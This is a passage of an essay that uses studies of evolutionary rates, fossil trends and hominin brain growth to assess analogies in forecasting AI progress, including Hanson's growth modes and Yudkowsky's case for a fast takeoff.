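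Estimates of how quickly species form have a similar problem. Biologists make these estimates from evolutionary trees, but they seldom draw a tree for a young group with only one or two species, so the young groups they include are those that happened to split quickly. De Lisle and Svensson note that this omission makes rates appear lower in older groups, even if every lineage has the same constant chance of splitting.

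In *Rates of phenotypic evolution* (2007), the evolutionary biologist Gene Hunt tested whether such problems explain the whole pattern. His measure, which is based on the random walk, is in simplified form the squared change divided by the number of generations. A random walk gives the same value over any interval. For the random walk described earlier, the value is 2² / 100 = 0.04 over 100 generations and 200² / 1,000,000 = 0.04 over a million.

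Hunt applied this measure to many series of fossils from successive layers of rock and to a smaller number of evolutionary trees. The values still fell as the interval grew, so these traits changed less over long periods than a random walk would predict from their short-term changes. Hunt concluded that the pattern is not simply a statistical artifact and probably reflects stabilizing selection, in which individuals with intermediate trait values leave the most offspring.

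Harmon and colleagues are more cautious, and think that measurement error almost certainly contributes to the pattern in traits but that there is substantial evidence for other causes too. Following Hunt's later work, they treat a rate as a parameter of a model of evolution, meaningful only if the model is adequate. On this view, much of the apparent fall in rates occurs because researchers fit steady trends or random walks to organisms that were not evolving in either way.

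### Whether evolution has sped up

If evolution had really accelerated, measured rates would also be higher over shorter intervals, because short intervals ending in the present would cover only the fast recent period, while longer ones would include more of the slow past. Humans have altered habitats and imposed selection on other species, so some populations probably face unusually strong selection today.

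Harmon and colleagues reject human disturbance as a general explanation for the higher rates over short intervals. Rates also fall as the interval lengthens when researchers use only fossils, so short intervals give high rates even if they ended millions of years ago. If human disturbance were the cause, rates should have risen most where humans have had the greatest effect, rather than equally everywhere.

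### Stasis, limits and rare bursts

Gingerich attributes the pattern to the limited range of forms available to animals. The smallest living mammal, a shrew, weighs about 3 grams, and the largest, the blue whale, weighs about 100 tonnes. They differ by roughly 100 standard deviations of log body weight. In the random walk described earlier, a single population would typically move twice that far in a million generations, so even a trait with no overall direction would reach the limits of that range.

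For a rough estimate of how soon this could happen, suppose mammals began in the middle of the size range and moved randomly by 0.1 standard deviations per generation. Either limit would be 500 steps away. In a random walk, 95% of lineages remain within 1.96√*t* steps of the start after *t* generations, so lineages would begin to reach the limits after about (500 / 1.96)² ≈ 65,000 generations. At one generation per year, this is less than 1% of the roughly 60 million years that modern groups of mammals have existed. For the rest of that time, their size could fluctuate but not keep moving in one direction.

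The calculation assumes that a lineage can evolve freely between the size of a shrew and that of a whale. Most species stay within a much narrower range, so physical limits on mammal size can't be the main reason their sizes are stable.

In *The million-year wait for macroevolutionary bursts*, Uyeda, Hansen and colleagues (2011) proposed a model with narrower limits that occasionally move. They combined measurements of living populations, fossils and evolutionary trees, mostly of vertebrate body size. Changes stayed within bounds over intervals shorter than about a million years, but differences increased with time over intervals from 1 million to 360 million years. The best-fitting model had small fluctuations interrupted by rare but substantial bursts.

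They suggest that the fluctuations follow local conditions, while a burst marks a permanent move to a different way of life. According to a news release from Oregon State University, climate change alone does not seem to be the cause, because many species changed little while the climate changed dramatically. *Convergence in the size and frequency of macroevolutionary peak-shifts* summarizes earlier work as showing a similar sequence, with limited change for up to about a million years and rare large shifts after that.

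Bursts also help explain why rates depend on the interval. Suppose a lineage changes only during one 10,000-year period in every million years. A measurement made entirely within that period gives a rate 100 times the long-term average. Most other short intervals show no change, which fits the wide scatter in short-term rates that Harmon and colleagues point out.

In *Three modes of evolution*, Hansen (2024) argues that no single simple process can explain how measured rates depend on the time interval. On a log-log plot of rate against interval, measurements from fossil series have a slope of −1, so changes are as large over a hundred years as over a hundred thousand. Over longer periods the slope moves to −1/2, as in a random walk. Hansen also expects a slope near 0 over the shortest intervals and attributes the three slopes to distinct but connected modes of evolution. If that is right,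 a rate measured over one timescale cannot be extrapolated to another.

De Lisle and Svensson tested this proposal on 5,392 measurements of vertebrate body size. When they fitted three connected straight lines, the slopes were −0.72, −1.19 and −0.23, all significantly different from Hansen's values. A curve with eight segments fitted far better than one with three. In a small dataset of sexually selected traits, the slope was close to −1 over 3 to 26 generations, a range where Hansen expects a slope near 0.

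These results count against the exact values more than against the general idea. The slope in the body-size data does become steeper and then shallower, as Hansen predicts. The measurements also come from many different lineages, and with more than 5,000 measurements, even slight irregularities can justify adding another segment. But De Lisle and Svensson object more broadly that quite different processes can produce the same slope. Random changes in a population can produce a slope of −1/2, and so can selection towards an optimum that moves at random.

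Researchers still disagree, mostly about what they can learn from these slopes. Hunt, Hansen, and Uyeda and colleagues infer that something restrains evolution over intermediate periods. De Lisle and Svensson accept that evolutionary processes shape the data, but regard a negative slope as almost uninformative without a precise prediction to compare it with. They recommend plotting the amount of change against time instead. That plot supports part of the opposing view, since vertebrate body size shows little accumulated change except over the longest intervals.

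None of these findings shows diminishing returns. Under stabilizing selection, individuals far from the optimum leave fewer offspring in every generation, but the average trait hardly changes. The rate in darwins therefore approaches zero even though selection continues and the organisms may remain well adapted. Lenski's experiment measured fitness itself, so the slowdown there means that improvements became smaller or rarer, which a slow rate of change in a fossil tooth does not imply.

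### Comparing a recent burst with a long average

Harmon and colleagues warn that these patterns lead researchers to "confuse the young with the fast". A group that is a million years old tends to seem faster-evolving than one that is 100 million years old, even if both follow the same process. Two kinds of rate can also seem linked only because both are high in young groups.

Forecasters face the same problem when they compare recent progress with a historical average. In the random walk described earlier, the rate is typically 0.02 haldanes over the last 100 generations and 0.0002 over the last million. The change over the last 100 generations, 2 standard deviations, is typical of the 10,000 such periods in the million. But someone who compared the two rates would conclude that evolution had become a hundred times faster.

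The error is smaller when progress has a consistent direction, and it disappears if progress is perfectly steady, which real trends rarely are. Falconer's large mice gained 0.111 standard deviations per generation on average, but if the changes were normally distributed, about one generation in six gained more than 0.496. An observer who measured only one of those generations would have seen growth at more than four times the average rate, even though the underlying trend had not changed.

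Comparing periods of equal length avoids this problem. The comparison has to include quiet periods and count losses as negative, and it is safest to fix the length of the periods before looking at the results. When Gingerich averaged all the one-generation changes in the mice this way, the result matched the trend over longer intervals. The method can also reveal a real change of pace, such as the slowdown in Lenski's bacteria.

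Fossils are often too widely spaced for this. The best alternative is to plot total change against elapsed time, or to fit a model whose rate does not depend on the interval. Hunt's measure is independent of the interval for a random walk but not for a steady trend or for stasis, and Hunt doubts that any single measure can work for all three.

AI progress is recorded often enough to compare gains directly over intervals of equal length. A forecaster can compare the past year's gain on a benchmark with the gains in other single years, and a three-month jump with the changes in other three-month periods, including those in which little happened.

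## Long trends in the fossil record: body size, diversity and animal brains

Rates measured over unequal intervals are hard to compare, but researchers can instead plot a quantity against time. Palaeontologists have made such plots, spanning hundreds of millions of years, for the size of the largest organisms, the number of genera (groups of closely related species) and brain size.

### Two jumps in maximum size

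*Two-phase increase in the maximum size of life over 3.5 billion years* (Payne, Boyer and colleagues, 2009) estimates the volumes of the largest known fossils from each major division of geological time. The maximum rose by about 16 orders of magnitude. Two jumps of about six orders each account for three quarters of the rise, but together they took up only about a fifth of the history of life.

The first jump in maximum size came about 1.9 billion years ago with *Grypania*, most likely a eukaryote, an organism whose cells have a nucleus. Maximum size then stayed roughly constant for about a billion years. The second jump, between 600 and 450 million years ago, occurred among multicellular organisms. It ended with shelled cephalopods, relatives of the squid, that were nearly a million times larger than anything before the jump. The largest animals since then have been only about 30 times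 larger than those cephalopods. The giant sequoia, the largest living organism, is about 1,000 times larger than they were.

The dataset has only 93 entries, but each one is also an upper bound on the size of the many smaller fossils that people have collected. Even a tenfold error would matter little in a rise of 16 orders of magnitude. The date of the first jump is less certain, because some researchers interpret the oldest *Grypania* specimens as mats of microbes. If they are right, the jump could have come as late as 1.6 billion years ago, but it would still have been about as large.

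Each jump required a more complex kind of organism, first the eukaryotic cell and then the multicellular body. Complexity alone was apparently not enough, since the oldest definite multicellular eukaryote, a red alga, lived about 600 million years before the second jump began. Both jumps roughly coincided with rises in atmospheric oxygen, and Payne and colleagues suggest that organisms could grow larger only once there was enough oxygen. They did not test this against other explanations. If they are right, the environment caused the long plateau, and we can infer little from it about how many useful mutations remained.

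The shape of the curve again depends on the scale. Animals have grown by 1.5 orders of magnitude since the second jump, which looks minor on a logarithmic scale. But that is a factor of about 32, so about 97% of the increase in volume up to the blue whale, measured in cubic metres, came after the jump.

### How a maximum can rise without selection for size

Biologists distinguish driven trends, in which lineages tend to change in one direction, from passive trends, in which they merely spread out from a starting point near a limit. Suppose 1,000 lineages begin at the smallest possible size. Every million years, each grows or shrinks by a factor of about 1.26, with equal probability, but none can fall below the starting size. The table shows how far above the starting size they would typically be, in orders of magnitude.

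| Time elapsed | Middle lineage | Largest lineage |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million years | 0.7 | 3.4 |
| 400 million years | 1.3 | 6.9 |
| 900 million years | 2.0 | 10.3 |

After 900 million years the largest lineage is about 20 billion times the minimum size, even though large size never gave an advantage. The maximum rises because lineages have room to spread only toward larger sizes. It would rise further if there were more lineages, since one of them would be more likely to reach an extreme size.

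In a passive trend of this kind, the maximum increases with the square root of time. Payne and colleagues argue that a single process like this cannot explain the history of life's maximum size. The next table compares their approximate figures with a square-root curve with the same total increase over 3.5 billion years.

| Period | Observed increase (orders of magnitude) | Square-root curve |
|---|---|---|
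| 3.5 to 1.9 billion years ago, including the first jump | 7 | 10.8 |
| 1.9 billion to 600 million years ago | about 0 | 3.7 |
| 600 to 450 million years ago | 6 | 0.4 |
| 450 million years ago to the present | 3 | 1.1 |

The mismatch rules out steady diffusion, but it does not show that selection favoured large bodies throughout. Lineages could also have spread passively up to a size limit that rose twice.

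In a driven trend, the smallest members of a group also tend to get larger over time, and descendants are usually larger than their ancestors even in lineages far above the minimum size. Life as a whole does not show the first pattern, because tiny bacteria remain abundant and living organisms now span more than 22 orders of magnitude in size.

### Mammals after the dinosaurs

Mammals show a rise and a plateau much more clearly. Felisa Smith led a 2010 study of the largest land mammals on each continent. While dinosaurs were alive, the largest mammals weighed about 10 kilograms. After the dinosaurs died out 66 million years ago, the maximum weight grew almost exponentially, then levelled off from about 40 million years ago. The heaviest land mammals eventually reached about 17 tonnes.

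An increase from 10 kilograms to 17 tonnes takes 10.7 doublings. If nearly all of them occurred by 40 million years ago, each took about 2.4 million years. If that pace had continued, the largest land mammals would now weigh more than a million tonnes.

Smith and colleagues found similar growth and limits on different continents and among both plant-eaters and meat-eaters. They attributed the growth mainly to mammals filling roles that the extinction had left vacant, and the limit to temperature and available land area. Nobody could have predicted when the growth would end from an exponential curve fitted to the first 25 million years, even if the fit was good.

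### Exponential or levelling diversity

For the number of genera, palaeontologists disagree about the shape of the curve itself. If each genus gives rise to new ones at a constant rate, and that rate exceeds the rate of extinction, diversity grows exponentially. If genera compete for limited space and food, growth should slow as the world fills up. The usual model for this is the logistic curve,

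d*N*/d*t* = *rN*(1 − *N*/*K*),

where *N* is the number of genera, *r* is the initial growth rate and *K* is the number at which growth stops. In the exponential model the term in brackets is missing.

In the 1970s and 1980s Jack Sepkoski fitted linked logistic curves to the number of marine families (the rank above genera), with a plateau of more than 200 million years. In 1995 Michael Benton argued that diversity had grown exponentially both in the sea and on land. Raw counts of marine genera also rise steeply over roughly the last 100 million years, which seems to favour continued growth.

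But younger rocks are more plentiful and easier to collect from. Suppose an ancient sea and a younger one each contained 1,000 equally common genera, and collectors found 1,000 fossils from the first and 3,000 from the second. They would expect to find about 632 genera in the older sea and 950 in the younger one, an apparent increase of 50% even though both had the same number. Living genera add another bias. If a genus is alive today and its only fossil is 50 million years old, researchers who count it as present throughout the interval fill a gap that they would have left open for an extinct genus.

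In 2008, John Alroy and colleagues corrected for uneven sampling in records of about 3.5 million fossil specimens of marine invertebrates. With older counting methods, they reproduced the steep recent rise in diversity. With standardized samples, the rise was modest, and there was no clear trend after the middle of the Cretaceous, roughly 100 million years ago. Diversity in the past 23 million years was less than twice its level in the middle of the Palaeozoic, some 400 million years ago.

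Correction can also hide real growth. If the younger sea had contained 2,000 genera, twice as many as the older sea, a sample of 1,000 fossils from it would include about 787 of them. The older sea's sample would include 632, so the increase would appear to be 25% instead of 100%. Newer methods reduce this problem by sampling each period until the genera found account for the same share of all its fossils. Results for hard-shelled marine invertebrates may not apply to insects or flowering plants, so diversity could have levelled off in the sea while continuing to grow on land.

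The dispute affects how to interpret the timing of rare innovations. Giovanni Mussini, an earth scientist at Cambridge, finds that the preconditions for human-like intelligence, such as complex brains and tool use, all appeared within roughly the last 102 million years, and attributes this clustering to exponential diversification. Exponential growth could have this effect. Suppose the number of lineages has long doubled every 100 million years, and each lineage has a constant chance of producing a given innovation. Half of all such innovations would then fall in the last 100 million years. If the number of lineages had instead been constant for 500 million years, only a fifth would. On the exponential account, innovations become more frequent because there are more lineages, while each lineage is no more likely to innovate than before.

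### Animal brains before the hominins

Estimates of brain growth depend on whether they use brain mass or brain size relative to the body. The roboticist Hans Moravec uses mass, and estimates that the largest nervous systems doubled about every 15 million years, from less than a millionth of a gram half a billion years ago to several kilograms now. Several abrupt declines interrupted these roughly 33 doublings. Much of the increase came with larger bodies, since larger animals generally have larger brains.

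Relative brain size is closer to what people usually mean by brain evolution. In a message titled *Re: Fermi's Paradox, again*, the economist Robin Hanson wrote that it had risen "somewhat steadily" in mammals and birds since the extinction of the dinosaurs. More recent fossil evidence contradicts this for early mammals. According to the study quoted in MindBlog's *The road to our larger brains* (2022), their brains at first became smaller relative to their bodies, because body mass grew faster. Several groups independently evolved much larger relative brain sizes, but only in the Eocene, which began about 56 million years ago. This increase came mainly from growth in regions that process the senses.

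The trend is also far from universal. *Brain Size Is Not A Filter*, a post on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, quotes a study of 511 living and fossil mammal species in which brain growth varied widely between groups and tended to occur in those whose living members are social. PsyPost's *Humans are the exception* describes a 2024 study in which relative brain size rose consistently in primates, rodents and carnivores, but not in all mammals. Brain size also reached a ceiling in the largest animals, perhaps because brain tissue uses so much energy. The University of Reading's *Brain size riddle solved as humans exceed evolution trend* (2024) also emphasizes that the largest animals do not have proportionally bigger brains.

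A rising maximum in brain size could therefore be partly a passive trend. Early animals had almost no brain, so brain size could hardly decrease, and as lineages multiplied and diverged, some would have reached large sizes by chance. Independent increases in several groups are better evidence that selection favoured larger brains in some ways of life, though evidently not everywhere. The forum post *On the unlikelihood of intelligent life* quotes an argument that tens of millions of years of separate evolution in isolated lands such as Madagascar and New Zealand produced nothing more human-like than what was there at the start. This is weak evidence against a trend in brain size, because an animal can evolve a larger brain without becoming more like a human, but it does count against a general tendency towards human-like intelligence.

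### Hanson's sequence of growth modes

Hanson's *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008) divides history into eras of steady exponential growth, each of which gave way abruptly to a much faster one, and treats brain growth as the earliest biological part of this pattern. The essay gives no doubling time for brains, but *The Singularity and economic history* (2011) quotes Hanson's estimate that the human population in the hunting era grew 150 times faster than animal brains had, which implies a doubling time of about 34 million years for brains.

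| Era | Quantity that grew | Doubling time | Doublings | Speedup over previous era |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | Brain size | 34 million years | 16 | |
| Hunting | Human population | 225,000 years | 9 | 150 times |
| Farming | Farming population and output | 900 years | 7 | 250 times |
| Industry | World economic output | 15 years | 10 by 2008 | 60 times |

Hanson argues that within an era, innovators use up the easy ideas, which slows growth, but a larger economy lets more people look for new ones, and these two effects roughly cancel out. Only a few innovations, such as farming, have changed the growth rate.

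A sum of exponentials can produce such sudden transitions without any single moment of change. Suppose industry starts at a thousandth of the economy and doubles every 15 years, while farming output doubles every 900. Industry catches up after about 150 years. For most of that time it barely affects the total, and soon afterwards it determines the growth rate. Hanson (1998), in *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes*, found that a sum of four exponentials fitted two million years of estimated world output well. A combination of hunting, farming and industry in which each new mode could either replace or complement the previous one also fitted well.

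Hanson extends the pattern by one step, forecasting that if another transition sped up growth as much as the last two, the world economy would double in "somewhere from a week to a month". His stated speedups imply a slower range, because dividing 15 years by 60 gives three months and dividing it by 250 gives about three weeks. If the change were as gradual as the Industrial Revolution, output would be doubling every year within three years of the first noticeable change in growth, and might increase a millionfold in the two years after that. Hanson considers machine intelligence the most plausible cause, particularly computer emulations of human brains.

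The number of doublings in earlier eras gives a rough date for the next transition. Industry had already doubled more times than hunting or farming did, so by that comparison a transition would be overdue. Hanson expects the next transition around 2075 if industry lasts for 16 doublings, as the brain era did. At 15 years per doubling, the remaining six doublings would take until nearly 2100.

Hanson offers all this tentatively. The 1998 paper says the data "weakly" suggest a new mode within a century, and Hanson acknowledges in the essay that earlier eras are more speculative. Hanson also says in a post on Overcoming Bias that the essay's published opening was too bold. It said Hanson expected a transition more dramatic than the agricultural and industrial revolutions, whereas the submitted draft said only that one might be just as dramatic.

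### Few eras and a free choice of series

The table contains only three speedups. If they were a random sample from a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a 95% prediction range for the next one would run from about 4 to about 4,700 times. The economy's new doubling time could then range from four years to a little over a day. The range also assumes that another transition will happen and that the eras are comparable, and three examples cannot establish either.

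The brain era makes the sequence look longer, but its figures depend on the choice of series. With Moravec's doubling time, human hunters grew in number only 67 times faster than brains had grown, instead of 150. The transition date changes more, moving to around 2350 if industry had to match Moravec's 33 doublings. A forecaster who chose the body mass of land mammals would find an era of exponential growth that ended in a 40-million-year plateau, with no faster mode afterward. Hanson's list also changes the quantity being measured, from brain size to population to economic output, and Hanson suggests a possible earlier era in which the growing quantity was the universe itself.

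Yudkowsky raised the problem of selection in a 2008 exchange of blog posts, reprinted in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). He argued that using the name "singularity" for all the past transitions and then for a future self-improving AI comes close to assuming the conclusion. The dispute is over whether these events belong together, and grouping them by their sudden growth makes the next event look like another member of the group. Hanson replied that the grouping was not arbitrary, because it relied on concepts from economic growth research that thousands of researchers had tested over decades.

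Yudkowsky also objected that Hanson predicted the same doubling time whether the next major innovation was a self-improving AI or a series of drugs that each raised IQ by five points. Hanson answered that his estimate was unconditional, an average over all the innovations that might come next. That forecast is coherent but gives little guidance to someone who already knows which innovation is coming.

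### Why fossils do not record fitness

More fundamentally, growth in size or numbers need not track improvement. Yudkowsky gives the example of a new kind of wolf that hunts 20% better but uses 10% more energy. It outcompetes the old kind and spreads, but if the supply of rabbits is fixed, the same land may support fewer wolves than before. A count of wolves would then show a decline, even though selection had produced a better hunter.

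Complexity is no more reliable as a measure. Yudkowsky cites the biologist George Williams, who pointed out in the 1960s that the supposedly simple liver fluke has a more elaborate life cycle than a frog. The fluke passes through a swimming stage, several stages inside a snail and a dormant stage on grass before it matures in a sheep. Williams also noted that fishery biologists fear lampreys and other archaic fishes because these fishes compete so effectively with modern ones. A fish can keep an ancient body plan for hundreds of millions of years and still be well adapted to its current environment.

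In the debate, Hanson tried to test Yudkowsky's claim that changes to the search process, such as sex, produce the great accelerations in evolution against the fossil record. He listed five dramatic events in the early fossil record, from the first cells to the first animals, and judged that at most two matched the changes Yudkowsky had emphasized. Yudkowsky replied that such events are a poor measure of how fast selection works. For example, the Cambrian explosion looks dramatic partly because the groups that split during it became very different later, though they may have been quite similar at the time.

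Yudkowsky would instead measure how long a new adaptation takes to replace an old one after conditions change. Lenski's group can make a closely related measurement because it keeps ancestral bacteria alive in a freezer and can grow them in competition with their descendants. Paleontologists can't do the same with an Ordovician cephalopod and a modern squid, and fossils seldom show which of two variants left more offspring.

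## Hominin brain growth and the argument that returns did not diminish

Hominin skulls are the fossils that matter most to the debate about AI takeoff, because they record the growth of the organ behind human intelligence. Yudkowsky rests part of his case for a fast takeoff on them. The argument has five steps:

1. The search process stayed the same. Mutation, recombination and selection worked in much the same way throughout mammalian evolution, with no innovation as fundamental as sex.
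2. Hominin cognition improved at a linear or slightly faster pace. Going from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as going from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*.
3. The benefit of each new mutation cannot have collapsed along the way, because mutations with tiny benefits spread slowly and usually disappear.
4. One species pulled far ahead. If each advance had cost much more than the last, other species should have nearly caught up.
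5. A mind that uses its growing ability to improve itself should therefore accelerate, since steady selection from outside was enough to produce steady gains.

The first four steps are about the return curve, and the fifth adds feedback. Yudkowsky expects a "bottleneck or breakthrough", in which a self-improving system either stalls early or takes off, and few systems make slow, steady progress.

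He grants that selection on brains probably intensified, because as hominins did more with their brains, their survival depended more on having better ones. But he thinks only a "baroque interpretation" could read the record as evidence of diminishing returns.

### Gradual, stepped or accelerating growth

*Pattern and process in hominin brain size evolution are scale-dependent* (Du, Zipkin and colleagues, 2018) compared six models of how hominin brain size changed, including gradual growth, a random walk, and long stability broken by a jump. It used published brain volumes for hominins that lived between 3.2 million and 500,000 years ago, averaged over 200,000-year periods. Gradual growth fitted these averages far better than the other five models did.

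Average hominin brain size can rise because brains grow within a lineage, a larger-brained species appears, or a smaller-brained one dies out. Du and colleagues estimated that growth within lineages accounted for 88% of the increase if they divided the fossils into few species, and 64% if they divided them into many. Much of the remaining 12% to 36% came from the appearance of *Homo* about two million years ago and the later loss of smaller-brained relatives. *Through Time and Across Traits* (2026) recalls an older view, held by Stephen Jay Gould and Niles Eldredge, that the whole trend came from the success of some unchanging species over others. Du and colleagues' estimates contradict that view.

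Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, using 285 skulls spanning about seven million years. They separated change within species from differences between species and adjusted for body mass. Relative brain size grew over time within species, and faster in more recent ones. The correlation between a species' rate of growth and how recently it lived was 0.74, or 0.9 without the Neanderthals, whose brains grew fastest.

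Many of the inputs were uncertain, and 184 of the skulls had no body mass estimate of their own. Püschel and colleagues therefore repeated each analysis on 1,000 versions of the data, with different plausible ages, body masses, species assignments and family trees. They found growth within species throughout. The acceleration is less certain because recent species tend to have shorter records, and evolutionary rates usually look higher over shorter intervals. *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis* (Miller, Barton and Nunn, 2019) also reports acceleration, based on comparisons across primates. It puts the human brain at 238% above the expected size for a primate of our body mass, or about 3.4 times that size.

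Other researchers see steps. Gingerich (2022), in *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size*, combined 14 earlier studies into a series of 233 specimens and averaged them over periods of 100,000 years. This gave two phases of growth and two of stability:

| Phase | Approximate dates (years ago) | Brain size |
|---|---|---|
| I | 3.2 to 2.0 million | Stable |
| II | 2.0 to 1.5 million | Growing |
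| III | 1.5 million to 700,000 | Stable |
| IV | 700,000 to 10,000 | Growing |

On these dates, brains grew during less than two fifths of the record. But the boundaries between phases are blurred, and the pattern depends on the averaging period. The growth phases look like random change when the data are averaged over periods of 50,000 years. With 200,000-year periods, they remain directional and the stable phases look random. A single line fitted to all the data shows only steady growth.

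*Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited* (2026) also describes an abrupt change. Australopithecines had brains as large as expected for primates of their body size, and relative brain size began to rise steeply when *Homo* appeared about 2.5 million years ago. Tattersall, Raia and Grimaud-Herve (2023), in *Endocranial volumes and human evolution*, call the overall increase in hominin brain size extremely episodic and irregular.

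Despite their disagreements, these studies support a limited version of Yudkowsky's second step. Hominin brains grew about threefold in the last three million years, without the steady slowdown seen in Lenski's bacteria. But their growth included pauses of up to a million years, so only the long-term average can be called steady.

### The choice of scale and of fossils

Gingerich's single line rises from about 375 cubic centimetres 3.2 million years ago to about 1,410 at present, doubling every 1.7 million years. This growth can be called "linear" because it is steady on a logarithmic scale, but it can also be called "moderately superlinear" because the rate in cubic centimetres rises almost fourfold, from about 160 per million years to about 590.

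Yudkowsky's comparison of named species is even more sensitive. He puts 3.2 million years between *Australopithecus* and *Homo erectus*, and 1.8 million between *Homo erectus* and *Homo sapiens*. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* gives *Australopithecus* a brain volume of about 450 cubic centimetres. *Correlates of Vocal Tract Evolution in Late Pliocene and Pleistocene Hominins* (2025) gives about 1,350 for *Homo sapiens* and between 900 and 1,150 for most *Homo erectus* populations. But the fossils from Dmanisi in Georgia, which many researchers consider early *Homo erectus*, had only 550 to 775. The table shows growth per million years, calculated from the midpoint of each range.

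| Volume used for *Homo erectus* | From *Australopithecus* to *H. erectus* | From *H. erectus* to *H. sapiens* |
|---|---|---|
| 1,025 cm³ (most populations) | 180 cm³, or 29% | 181 cm³, or 17% |
| 660 cm³ (Dmanisi) | 66 cm³, or 13% | 383 cm³, or 49% |

Growth was linear in cubic centimetres and slowed in percentage terms with the larger volume, but accelerated on both scales with the smaller one. The Dmanisi fossils are about 1.8 million years old, which matches the date better, so this comparison mildly favours Yudkowsky. But the conclusion can reverse with the choice of skull, which makes it weak evidence about a return curve, and Yudkowsky calls the comparison "incredibly oversimplified".

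### Whether brains have shrunk

Hominin brain growth seems to have ended. Gingerich finds a slight reduction in brain size since the last ice age, and some Neanderthals may have had larger brains than people do now. In 2021 Jeremy DeSilva and colleagues dated the decrease to about 3,000 years ago and suggested that it happened because people in complex societies could rely more on shared knowledge. Brian Villmoare and Mark Grabowski reanalysed the data in 2022 and found no such decrease. They argued that the 2021 study's sample represented the relevant period poorly.

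The timing is also uncertain in theory. *Why did the human brain size evolve?* (2025) compares the fossils with a model of brain and body development. In the model, brain size decreases by about 20 grams, less than 2% of a modern brain, but the decrease occurs about 180,000 years ago instead of within the last 10,000 years.

The argument treats brain growth as evidence that extra brain tissue was beneficial, so even a plateau complicates it by suggesting that further growth no longer was. Yudkowsky accepts that the returns may have levelled off recently, either because more brain tissue added less to thinking or because better thinking added less to reproduction. He adds that this would not mean people had become less intelligent, since a better-organized brain can do the same work in less space.

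### How hard selection was working

The fossil record shows how long brain growth took but not how much selection drove it, so Yudkowsky's concession about selection matters more than he allows. The next table uses Gingerich's long-term growth rate to calculate the gain in each million years, then divides it by an assumed amount of selection on brains. One column assumes constant selection, and the other assumes selection doubled every million years.

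| Period | Gain in volume | Gain per unit, constant selection | Gain per unit, doubling selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| First million years | 194 cm³ | 194 cm³ | 194 cm³ |
| Second million years | 293 cm³ | 293 cm³ | 147 cm³ |
| Third million years | 445 cm³ | 445 cm³ | 111 cm³ |

If the strength of selection doubled every million years, returns that appear to be accelerating would be diminishing. The strength of selection can't be measured directly from fossils, so the skulls are compatible with both columns.

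Yudkowsky considers much larger increases in selection, up to a thousandfold, and gives two replies. First, one might expect such intense selection to produce a largely new organ, but the human brain looks like an enlarged chimpanzee brain. He explains that mutations that depend on one another have to spread in sequence, which limits how much new machinery can evolve in a few hundred thousand generations. Second, more selection should have produced more cognitive improvement, so he would infer that the gap between humans and chimpanzees is very large and returns were linear, rather than that the gap is small and returns diminished. Neither reply rules out the moderate increase in the table.

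Du and colleagues offer an indirect estimate of how strong selection was. They multiplied a trait's capacity to evolve, *e*, by the strength of selection on it, *β*, to get proportional growth per generation:

growth over *t* generations = (1 + *eβ*)^*t*.

For brain size they took *e* = 0.00006 from data on living people, and *β* = 0.28 from studies of selection on many kinds of traits. A *β* of 0.28 means an animal with a 1% larger trait has about 0.28% more offspring. With these values, brains should grow by a factor of 1.2 over 300,000 years, or about 11,110 generations.

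Within lineages, brains grew more slowly than that in every period except 1.7 to 1.4 million years ago. Matching the average would require a *β* of 0.14, which gives growth of about 10% in 300,000 years, and selection that weak is hard to distinguish from none. Brain evolution in *Homo* was slow compared with selection in living populations, though *Evolving a Field* (2026) remarks that it seems quite rapid at first glance. Du and colleagues conclude that selection for larger brains came in episodes, separated by periods of stability or random drift too short to see in the fossils.

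If so, the number of generations is a poor measure of effort. Returns would be higher than the record suggests if selection was active for only a small fraction of the time, and they would diminish if that fraction grew.

Hubbe and Harvati (2026), in *Evolutionary drivers of encephalization and facial reduction in the genus Homo*, question whether steady selection was involved at all. They measured the shape and size of 63 fossil skulls and 24 recent ones, arranged them in two lineages leading to modern humans and Neanderthals, and compared six models of change. The main change in braincase shape was toward greater height and breadth. For this change, a random walk received 96% of the statistical support in the human lineage and 93% in the Neanderthal one, while gradual directional selection received 4% and 2%. For overall braincase size, the best models were forms of stasis.

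This is weaker evidence against selection than the percentages suggest. The human lineage is represented by only six groups of skulls, which gives five changes. Even if all five went the same way, chance alone would produce that one time in 16. The directional selection model fitted the main shape change better before Hubbe and Harvati penalized it for its extra adjustable parameter. When they left out the earliest *Homo* fossils, the results for Neanderthals shifted toward models of sudden change or movement toward an optimum. They acknowledge that the data may be too sparse to test such models properly.

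### Larger brains with diminishing returns

Yudkowsky also has to connect brain growth to cognition. He claims that brains grew because extra brain tissue became more valuable to its owner, presumably because the brain was better organized. He does not treat volume as a direct measure of intelligence.

Yudkowsky argues from the brain's energy use that returns to brain size and to cognition cannot have diminished sharply. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. If a mutation let the brain do the same work with 19%, and further thinking brought little benefit, selection should favour a smaller brain and leave the saved energy for other uses. Hominin brains grew instead. Yudkowsky compares this with cheaper lighting, which can lead people to buy so much more light that they spend more on it in total.

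A simple model shows what this inference assumes. Suppose a brain of volume *V* brings a fitness benefit of *b* ln(*V*), so that each extra cubic centimetre adds less than the one before, and costs *c* per cubic centimetre. Selection favours growth until the benefit of a little more brain, *b*/*V*, equals its cost, *c*. The best volume is therefore

*V* = *b*/*c*.

If the penalty for each cubic centimetre of brain falls to a third, the best volume triples, say from 450 to 1,350 cubic centimetres, even though returns diminish throughout. The same happens if *b* triples because cognition becomes more important to survival. But if better organization makes each cubic centimetre twice as effective, the benefit rises from *b* ln(*V*) to *b* ln(2*V*), which equals *b* ln(2) + *b* ln(*V*). The added term doesn't depend on volume, so the best volume stays the same. In this model, brains grow only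 when the penalty falls or cognition becomes more important.

Larger brains probably did become easier to fuel. Hubbe and Harvati suggest that hominins escaped earlier limits on brain size as they ate more meat and learned to cook, which often makes food more nourishing. They did not test this explanation directly, but it is a plausible alternative to rising returns. Available energy may therefore have set a changing limit on brain size, with brains growing only when that limit loosened.

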